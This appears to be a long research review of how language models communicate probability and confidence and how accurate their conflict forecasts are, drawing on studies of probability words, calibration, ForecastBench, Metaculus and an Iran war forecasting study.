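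None of these people had to interpret the phrase "low confidence", which readers tend to misread. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. The confidence terms shifted people's probability estimates more than they changed the width of the range people considered plausible, although low confidence should mainly widen that range. The analysts made this mistake too.

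Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, found that adding a numerical range to a probability phrase helped people understand the phrase but not the confidence level, even when the width of the range depended on that level. In a later experiment with 510 people, participants' approval of a military operation matched the stated confidence more closely when they were told why the analyst was uncertain. This evidence is limited and comes from hypothetical military decisions, but it favors explaining the reason for the uncertainty over relying on the confidence label.

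### The other meaning of "confidence"

In machine learning, "confidence" usually means the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose someone asks whether A will attack B this month, and an assistant replies, "No. Confidence: 90%." A machine learning researcher would infer a 10% chance of attack, while an intelligence officer might infer that the assistant has excellent evidence for its "no". On a yes-or-no question, a researcher may also use "low confidence" to mean a probability near 50%, but an analyst who has closely studied an evenly balanced situation can have high confidence in a 50% estimate.

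People also mix the two meanings in ordinary speech. WUSF describes the leader of the bin Laden team as putting his "confidence level" at 90% or 95%, though that was his estimate of the likelihood. Even if a model's confidence rating accurately reflects its internal state, a user can't learn from the rating what evidence the forecast is based on.

An assistant should therefore give the probability of the event itself, with a deadline, and explain the basis in plain words instead of attaching a confidence level. It could write:

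"There is about a 30% chance that A attacks B by the end of March. I based this mainly on how earlier build-ups ended, because I found no independent reporting on A's orders. Other forecasters' estimates range from 15% to 45%. There is about a one-in-three chance that Tuesday's talks collapse. If they do, I would raise my estimate to 60%, and if they don't, I would lower it to 15%."

The numbers are consistent, since one-third of 60% plus two-thirds of 15% is 30%. If the assistant has no basis for the figures about the talks, it can still say that a collapse would raise its estimate and progress would lower it.

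## Do language models use probability words as people do?

When an assistant writes "an attack is unlikely" without giving a number, readers can infer its estimate only if it uses "unlikely" roughly as they do. It might mean a different probability than they do, or use the word too inconsistently for any one probability to fit. Researchers have looked for both problems, but mostly on questions unrelated to war.

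*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that early language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, barely responded to probability words. By 2024, models gave sensible numbers for these words, but not always the same ones as people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-4's interpretations of 17 expressions with those of 123 people and found significant differences for 12. The medians matched for "almost certain" and "about even" but were 15 points apart for "likely" and 10 apart for "unlikely". Prompting in Chinese instead of English usually made little difference, but it moved GPT-4's median for "we doubt" by 40 points.

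Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, told ten models that, for example, Sonia believes rain is "unlikely", and asked how probable she thinks it is. Seven models answered much as people did. But when the statement was a checkable fact, whether it was true affected the models' answers far more than people's. ChatGPT also wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. The vaccine headline may be better for the public, but an assistant that summarized a government's estimate of an attack this way would be presenting its own view as the government's.

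### Nineteen models, eleven expressions

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used eleven expressions: "impossible", "possible", "certain", "almost certain", "even chance", "likely", "unlikely", "very likely", "very unlikely", "probable" and "improbable". One prompt asked for the probability, as a single whole number, that "the event described by the word" would happen. Another also asked for a short explanation. Each model answered each prompt ten times per word, and the researchers compared the results with the averages Mosteller and Youtz had collected from studies of people.

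The models ranked the words in the same order as people. They also gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but this is less impressive because the prompt defined those three points on the scale.

The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. The human average combines people who take "possible" to mean a chance near zero with others who take it to mean a chance near 50%. The size of the gap also depends on which human studies are used. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, merged older studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. Their value for "possible" is 46%, only five points below the models' average. ODNI left the word out of the ICD 203 scale, and an assistant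 has good reason to avoid it too when stating odds.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally gave higher numbers than people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, a difference of about 11 points. The models' sum was also about seven points higher for "probable" and "improbable", and three points higher for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

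The shift may be larger for negative words. With the first prompt, it was 2.1 points larger on average, but the median difference was only 0.9 points and the evidence was borderline (p-values of 0.05 and 0.067). With explanations, the difference wasn't significant. Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry suggestive rather than established.

If a model uses "unlikely" for the same probability it assigns to the word when interpreting text, people will tend to infer a lower chance of war than the model estimated. But this difference of about five percentage points is small compared with the disagreement among readers. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers' best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 points.

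Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's, and it caused errors in some models. GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning sometimes led it to give "impossible" a probability of 50%, and at least once 90%. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. The researchers tried only one wording of each prompt, so another wording might have a different effect.

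### Against the ICD 203 bands

The pair totals allow a rough comparison with ICD 203. The table below adds half of each pair's shift to the human value that Duan and colleagues compiled for each word. For "unlikely", that is 20% plus about five points, or about 25%. Except for "even chance", the model values are therefore estimates rather than published averages, and they assume that both words in a pair shifted equally.

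| Term | ICD 203 band | People | 19 models (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | 5–20% | 12% | 13% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 20% | 25% |
| improbable | 20–45% | 15% | 18% |
| even chance | 45–55% | 50% ("tossup") | 50% |
| likely | 55–80% | 66% | 71% |
| probable | 55–80% | 68% | 72% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 85% | 87% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | 92% | no opposite to estimate from |

The models place only "improbable" outside its ICD 203 band, by about two points, which is within the error of this method. The models may be slightly closer to the directive than people are. People put "unlikely" at the bottom of its band, "almost certain" below its band, and "remote" at 7%, above the directive's 5% limit.

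An individual model can miss a band even when the average across models falls within it. Across the 19 models, the total for "likely" and "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about five points, and the total for "probable" and "improbable" had one of about seven. Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B differed most from people on the negative words.

### From a number to a word and back

A model may interpret probability words sensibly but still choose them badly. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it stood for. If a model described 30 as "unlikely" and then converted "unlikely" back to 22, its error was eight points. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

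A model that returns only *k* different numbers can't avoid some error. At best, it can divide the scale into *k* equal bands, each 100/*k* points wide, and return the middle of the right one. The average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, so the lowest possible average error is 25/*k* points. A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average error (points) | Lowest possible with its range of answers |
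|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

The last four models in the table would have done better by always returning 50. Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance, and Llama 3 8B's were borderline. For the other two, the second number reflected the first to some extent, but not enough to be useful.

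The best models did very well. GPT-5.5's average error was slightly lower than the roughly 4.7 points expected from someone who used ICD 203 perfectly, always choosing the right term and reading it as the middle of its band. But the test measures only whether a model is self-consistent. A model that called a 90% chance "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 90% would pass, even though it would badly mislead its users.

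In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) compared models' choice of probability phrases with the ranges given to those phrases in expert scales. They gave nine models simulated estimates of a probability, such as the risk of a flood or of cancer, and had them choose from seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same estimates, and the middle of that phrase's range was, on average, eight points from the correct probability. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, missed by 24 to 41 points.

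All nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong, although GPT-5.4's average bias was only about one point. The upward shift in Petridis and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite, since a model that interprets probability words as meaning higher probabilities than people do should choose words that are too weak. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so it isn't clear which way an assistant's wording will err. The expert ranges also came partly from the IPCC, where "likely" starts at 66%, compared with 55% in ICD 203.

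Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also asked the models for a phrase to show how certain each estimate was, which is close to what analysts mean by confidence. Even GPT-5.4 did poorly at this, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.96 for likelihood. Every model kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", much as analysts seem to default to "moderate" confidence. Stating the strength of the evidence in the prompt didn't help.

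The test was somewhat unfair, though, because even the least certain estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven points. "Completely uncertain" would have described any of them poorly, yet the scoring penalized models for never using it. When the researchers scored the phrases against the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, but it was still much worse at choosing these phrases than at choosing words for likelihood. This result supports explaining the evidence in a sentence rather than relying on a model to pick a confidence label.

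### What a model's "likely" has been worth

Researchers can check how often a model's answers are right when it uses the word "likely", instead of asking the model what the word means. Duan and colleagues did this with a method they call VOCAL. They prompted models to include uncertainty phrases in their answers, recorded which answers were right, and fitted a value to each phrase. The method averages the values of the phrases in an answer to predict the chance that the answer is right, and it looks for the values that give these predictions the best logarithmic score.

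In the simplest case, each answer contains one phrase, and the best value for a phrase is the share of answers containing it that were right. If 50 of a model's answers contain "probably" and 35 of them are right, the best value for "probably" is 70%, whatever people mean by the word.

Some phrases appear too rarely for this to work, so the method also pulls the values of similar phrases together. It judges similarity by shared *3-grams*, which for phrases this short presumably means runs of three letters. "Likely" would then closely resemble "unlikely" and share nothing with "probable". The pull is weak, but it could distort the values of rare phrases.

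The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on school science questions.

| Phrase | ICD 203 band | People | GPT-4o, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | none | 92% | 100% |
| sure | none | 83% | 84% |
| I think | none | 63% | 71% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | 92% | 68% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 55–80% | 66% | 0% |

All three ICD 203 terms fall far below their bands, and "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely". But the figures shouldn't be taken literally, because it is hard to believe that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely". The values run from exactly 0 to exactly 100, which suggests they may rank the phrases rather than give success rates. The researchers fitted them on only 300 questions from each set, so a rare phrase could depend on a handful of answers. The prompt also supplied a list of phrases to use, and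 a model that has to hedge may choose among them somewhat arbitrarily.

The refitted values helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school arithmetic, the human values scored 0.41 for GPT-4o, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and refitting raised this to about 0.6. GPT-4o reached 0.70 on science questions but only 0.57 on trivia. Values fitted to one model's science answers also worked fairly well for other models, so the models seem to use probability words in somewhat similar ways.

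Duan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3.1, two Qwen 2.5 models and two small Llama models, all of them now old. The questions covered arithmetic, medical exams, everyday physics, school science and trivia. None was a forecasting question, but the same idea applies easily to forecasts. A developer could not rely on the values for science questions, but could collect a model's worded forecasts, wait for the questions to resolve, and count how often the events it called "likely" happened.

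### Does the hedge match the model's own doubt?

A model can also hedge an answer that it would repeat every time, or state flatly an answer that it would change on the next try. Researchers call the match between wording and this internal consistency *faithfulness*. They estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how many of the new answers don't contradict the original. They then compare that share with how decisive the wording sounds. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) gives the usual formula:

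faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1961" and 12 of 20 further answers are compatible with 1961. Its confidence is 60%, but the unhedged statement conveys 100%, so the gap is 40 points and the faithfulness is 0.6. "He was probably born in 1961" would score 0.9 if it conveys about 70%.

A model that is nearly always consistent could score well by never hedging. To prevent this, researchers give each level of confidence equal weight when averaging the score, so that 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

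That score relies on what people take the words to mean, but a model might use them consistently with meanings of its own. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase. The typical error was 8 to 16 points, depending on the model, when those other sentences came from the same set of questions, and 12 to 29 points when they came from a different set.

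Most models kept their phrases in a similar order across sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "probably" or "perhaps". Larger models were more consistent across sets, but their confidence varied even less from phrase to phrase.

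Even a perfectly faithful hedge would reflect only how often a model gives the same answer, and a model can repeat a mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. For six of their 17 wrong answers, three further attempts all produced the same mistake. The models' stated confidence percentages separated right answers from wrong ones very well, scoring about 0.95, while agreement between attempts scored below 0.8.

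*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found agreement roughly twice as informative as stated confidence in open models, but it took about ten times as much computing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found neither measure reliable enough alone for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. The trivia questions were probably much easier than these. Kumaran's four models, which also rated their own answers, scored no higher than 0.68.

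The problem persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six leading laboratories, including in a condition where the relevant evidence was buried. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80%. Even a calibrated model will make some confident mistakes, but these models were right far less often than their stated confidence implied.

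Models also differ in how much confidence they express. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, and their average stated confidence ranged from about 62% to 88%. Stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The task is narrow and odd, but the result is a reason not to believe one assistant over another about a war just because it expresses more confidence.

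Language models' stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, the confidence that models stated in the same answers changed by four to eight points on average. If forecasts are as sensitive, the difference between a 65% and a 70% chance of war could come from the phrasing of the question.

None of these measures of faithfulness transfers directly to forecasts. A model that puts the chance of an attack at 30% could answer "no" every time someone asks whether the attack will happen. Its answers would all agree, but it should still say 30% rather than express certainty that there will be no attack. A better check is to ask for the probability many times, in varied wording, and see how widely the answers vary. A single reply of "32%" is too precise if the answers range from 15% to 50%. If they all fall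 near 30%, the model has a stable estimate, though it could still be wrong.

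## How good are models' conflict forecasts, and where is the precision false?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions about world events. There is much less evidence on how well AI forecasts wars, and most of it comes from models that are small or about two years old. It covers both overconfidence, which makes probabilities too extreme, and false precision, which can occur even when the probabilities are about right.

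### Against the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as they stood that autumn. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The index works out as

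100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the average Brier score, adjusted for how hard the questions were. This makes it possible to convert the scores back.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| general-purpose models | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

ForecastBench uses two kinds of questions. A program generates the "dataset" questions from databases such as ACLED, which records political violence around the world. The "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table. Also in July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The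 overall scores mix questions about violence with others about share prices, interest rates and the weather, so they don't show how well anyone forecasts wars.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. A few months earlier, the gap on market questions was still wide. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system.

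Market questions have another weakness as a test, because entrants are given the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11 had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. A good score may therefore mainly reflect skill at choosing when to keep the given price. An assistant has no market price to use when it forecasts a war that nobody is betting on.

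Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem with the old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026, when Metaculus's 95% confidence interval ran from the bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead.

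The choice of bots matters a lot, though. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points in the summer, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest on August 20. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

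These systems usually consist of a model like ChatGPT or Claude plus a program that takes it through a long research process, which makes them slower and more expensive than the assistants most people use (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) estimated that the underlying models were about six months behind the specialized systems. It also lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. These matter for war because people want to know how much more likely an attack becomes if the talks fail.

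### Five models and the war with Iran

Li and colleagues come closest to testing assistants on a real war. They chose 11 points in time around the start of the 2026 Iran war, from February 27, the day before the strikes began, to March 6. At each point, they gave five models the news published up to then, which grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and asked them three to five questions.

The models' forecasts averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 (certain and wrong) to 1 (certain and right). The models did best on economic effects (0.79), followed by the outbreak of the war (0.74). They did worst on the war's spread to other countries and on political signaling, such as what Iran's new leader would do (both 0.67).

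Li and colleagues suggest that economic events follow clearer chains of cause and effect than leaders' decisions do. That is plausible, but some of the economic questions were also easier. The highest average for any point, 0.85, came after Qatar halted its gas production, when one question was whether gas prices would rise. With only nine economic questions and seven on political signaling, a few easy or hard ones could account for the difference.

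The individual forecasts are more informative than the averages. The study publishes scores instead of probabilities, but a score equals the probability if the event happened, and one minus the probability if it didn't. Working backwards gives these figures:

| Model | US strikes on Iran | US prioritizes sanctions or diplomacy over force | Iran withdraws from non-proliferation commitments | Nuclear weapons used |
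|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% | 66% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% | 85% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80% | 60% | 85% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% | 80% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% | 95% | 15% |

The first two columns are forecasts for February 27. Three models rated both strikes and a preference for diplomacy as probable, and for all five models the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because neither question had a deadline and the United States could have put diplomacy first for a month and then attacked. Still, the models answered each question separately, and someone who asked GPT-5.4 only about diplomacy would have been much less worried than someone who asked only about strikes.

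The last two columns are forecasts for March 2. The models gave an average probability of 82% that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, but it had not done so by the time the study ended. Claude gave a probability of 66%, yet wrote that Iran was "unlikely to make a formal, explicit withdrawal" from the treaty in the near term. Claude may have counted lesser breaches, since the question asked about "commitments", not the treaty. A reader who saw only the 66% would not have known that Claude thought a formal withdrawal was unlikely.

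The estimates for nuclear weapons differ by a factor of five. This has little effect on the study's score, which is 0.97 for an answer of 3% and 0.85 for an answer of 15%, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to leave the region.

Some later news also seems to have leaked into the articles. The study reprints several answers to a question dated February 28 about whether Iran would retaliate. Claude gave 95%, and its reasons included that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases and that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader. The study's timeline dates his appointment to March 3. News sites often update a story without changing its date, which may explain this. Part of what Claude was asked to forecast was already in the articles, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

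### Why 0.72 is hard to interpret

The score in the Iran study is one minus the average absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. This rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an attack has probability p and reports r, the expected error is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p)

When p is above 50%, 1 − 2p is negative, so the expected error keeps falling as r rises, and the best report is always 100%. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. Here are the expected results for a forecaster who believes that the probability is 70%:

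| What the forecaster says | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Lower is better in both columns. Absolute error favors the false claim of certainty, and the Brier score favors honesty.

The effect is large enough to change the study's results. Rounding each of Gemini's 42 probabilities to the nearer of 0% and 100% would have raised its score from 0.75 to 0.83, well above any of the five models' actual scores, but worsened its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.167. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, while the other four scored between 0.73 and 0.75. GPT-5.4 may have forecast less well, or it may only have given more moderate probabilities.

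A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said either 83% or 17% would be right 83% of the time but average about 0.72, so an average of 0.72 doesn't mean that the models were right 72% of the time. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.50, so the models' forecasts were better than uninformed guesses. ForecastBench's index looks similar, but it averages the squared errors before taking the square root, so exaggerating a forecast doesn't improve the expected score.

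Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive estimates can inflate the score, and present the numbers as a supplement to their reading of the models' reasoning. They also don't treat the questions as a conventional benchmark. All 42 are about one war over eight days, and many of the outcomes depended on one another. Once the war had widened, for example, the answers to questions about airspace, shipping and evacuations were likely to change together, so the study provides much less independent evidence than 42 questions about different conflicts would.

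### Wars that get less attention

The Iran war received heavy news coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on 22 countries with very different amounts of coverage. Israel had about 64 English-language news articles for every violent event or protest in ACLED, while Myanmar had 0.29. The models answered yes or no to whether deaths from fighting over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level, which happened in 132 of 660 test cases.

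Nemkova measured performance by *F1*, which combines the share of a method's warnings that were right with the share of escalations it caught. A method that catches every escalation and gives no false warnings scores 1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| regression on recent deaths | 0.402 |
| Llama, given the country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, given the country and dates | 0.333 |
| always answering yes | 0.333 |
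| Llama, also given recent event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, also given recent event counts | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting.

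The comparison with the regression is less fair to the models than it looks. Nemkova writes that the models had all the information the regression had, but their prompts didn't contain it. The regression used recent deaths, how fast they were rising and how much they varied. The prompts gave only the country and the dates, or at most three months of event counts. The event counts made the models worse overall, which is more troubling, although GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had missed without them.

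Yes-or-no answers also hide differences in risk. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges that the chance of escalation is 20% in some months and 40% in others. The more likely answer is always no, so the forecaster gets an F1 of zero despite having useful information. GPT-4o answered no 120 times and was right 115 times, but those answers left out the remaining risk of about 4%. Someone who asks an assistant "Will there be a war?" and gets a plain "no" doesn't learn the remaining risk either.

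Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, tried asking models to reflect on their uncertainty in 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B. The model first predicted whether deaths would rise by more than 30% over the next two weeks. In some conditions it then reviewed its forecast. In the most elaborate condition, it diagnosed why it was uncertain and took a matching step, such as comparing sources one by one if they conflicted.

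The elaborate version raised F1 from 0.278 to 0.379, mostly because the model caught more escalations. Choosing the diagnosis at random reached 0.338, and the difference between 0.338 and 0.379 could be due to chance. But the model's stated confidence became no more useful. After statistical recalibration, the Brier score was 0.165 or 0.166 in all six conditions. Escalation happened in 21% of cases, so forecasting 21% every time would also have scored 0.166 (0.21 × 0.79). Recalibration can correct confidence figures that are consistently too high or too low, but it can't add information, and these figures seem to have contained almost none about which conflicts would escalate.

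Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested classification rather than forecasting. Four small open models, with three to seven billion parameters, read descriptions of past events in Nigeria and Cameroon and classified each one, for instance as a battle or as violence against civilians. The researchers took each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, not from anything it wrote. This confidence was usually too high. In Cameroon, when Llama's confidence was anywhere below 80%, it was right about 15% of the time.

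They then used *isotonic regression*, which replaces each confidence level with the success rate observed at that level, without reversing the order of the levels. This correction reduced Brier scores by an average of 27.7% for the Cameroonian events and 17.2% for the Nigerian ones. Multiplying the models' raw outputs by a single factor hardly helped, so the models weren't simply overconfident by the same amount everywhere. The study shows that internal confidence about conflict reports can mislead, but it provides little evidence about how an assistant's written forecast of a future attack would perform.

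None of these error rates should be applied to the assistants of late 2026. The professionals' lead over the best bots on Metaculus shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, and many current assistants can search for the recent reports that Nemkova's models lacked. The gap in coverage may persist, however, because assistants can't find reports that were never written. Prediction platforms also tend to post questions about conflicts that interest their users, so matching superforecasters on those questions is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for South Sudan would be.

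### Where the extra digits come from

Li and colleagues reprint one model's reasoning for its forecast that Iran would retaliate, which shows how it arrived at a falsely precise figure. The model first put the probability at 85–95%, then wrote, "I will select a specific number based on the weight of the evidence". It cited a news source's 90% estimate for a different event, a US strike, and chose 90% for the retaliation. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced its answer, but if this account is accurate, the real estimate was 85–95% and narrowing it to 90% added no information.

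Models' preference for round numbers also suggests false precision. Of Gemini's 42 probabilities in the Iran study, 38 were multiples of five. The other four could be midpoints of five-point ranges such as 85–90%, which the researchers may have converted to single numbers. Rounding isn't a fault in itself, but a reader may take "65%" to exclude 60% and 70%, when the model may rarely use the values between multiples of five.

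Telling models to avoid round numbers doesn't seem to give them finer judgment. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 forecasting questions. The prompt that discouraged round numbers made the forecasts slightly less accurate on average, though the difference wasn't significant.

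The other prompts had a larger effect on how bold the forecasts were. With a warning about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind, the average forecast was 12 points away from 50%. With instructions to use Bayesian reasoning, in which the forecaster starts with a probability and updates it with each piece of evidence, the average distance was 20 points. Changing only the instructions therefore made a difference equivalent to forecasting 70% instead of 62%. Most prompts barely changed accuracy. The Bayesian prompt was one of only two that affected it significantly, and it made the Brier score worse by 0.030.

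The models tested were weak forecasters by current standards, with Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.23, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. The result is still a reason to be suspicious of forecasts that seem more rigorous because they show a calculation. When an assistant multiplies several guessed probabilities to reach 43.2%, the decimal comes from the multiplication and doesn't show that the forecast is that precise.

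*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives a small example of false precision from a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The model was given a description of a keen birdwatcher and asked for the probability that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it gave 2%. Asked for five estimates with a weight for each, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%. Their weighted average was 1.925%, but the three extra digits add no information.

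In a larger test, Jhang found that asking for weights could also make answers less accurate. On problems where the correct probability can be calculated from the figures provided, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for several estimates without weights. None of these problems involved war, but the result suggests caution about making an assistant produce an elaborate distribution just to make its answer look more careful.

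Models given the same evidence can also disagree by far more than the precision of their percentages would suggest. The five models in the Iran study read the same articles, but their estimates of the chance that Britain would become directly involved ranged from 15% (Qwen) to 65% (Gemini). Gemini gave weight to opposition politicians who wanted Britain to join the strikes. Claude, at 18%, pointed out that the Royal Navy had no warships in the Gulf. Someone using only one of these models would not have seen the disagreement. Britain had not joined by the study's cutoff, so the lower estimates scored better, but one outcome can't show which estimate was more reasonable.

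### Evidence against the charge

People, like models, give probabilities that contradict each other. One example is the *conjunction error*, which means rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. "Iran closes the strait and oil prices double" can't be more likely than "oil prices double", but people often make this mistake because the added detail makes a better story. Jhang cites work by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made the error in 18.8% of its judgments and people made it in 58.5% of theirs. Nearly one in five is still too many for an assistant that people consult about a war, but a human forecaster's numbers might not be more coherent.

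de Neufville goes further and writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". This is one experienced forecaster's impression. It also concerns specialized systems, which have more opportunity to check their answers than an assistant that replies at once. Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return forecasts, in which the parts and the total disagreed, show that a general-purpose model can still get this wrong.

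ForecastBench is also evidence that models' probabilities are informative. To match superforecasters on the Brier score, which penalizes large errors heavily, a system has to distinguish events that happen from those that don't and avoid being badly overconfident. This doesn't justify reporting every digit, since rounding to the nearest five percentage points worsens the score very little.

The Iran study offers some evidence that Gemini was not generally overconfident. On average, Gemini gave the answer it rated more likely, yes or no, a probability of 83.5%, and that answer was right on 35 of the 42 questions, or 83.3%. A match this close is partly luck, and the leaked news may have helped. Gemini was not reliable on every question, since it gave a 95% probability to Iran's withdrawal from its non-proliferation commitments.

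The same model gave 75% to US strikes and 65% to a preference for diplomacy, and nearly all its answers were multiples of five. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average even when its probabilities fit together poorly and are only approximate. A forecaster can also be consistent and use sensible round numbers, yet be far too confident about everything.

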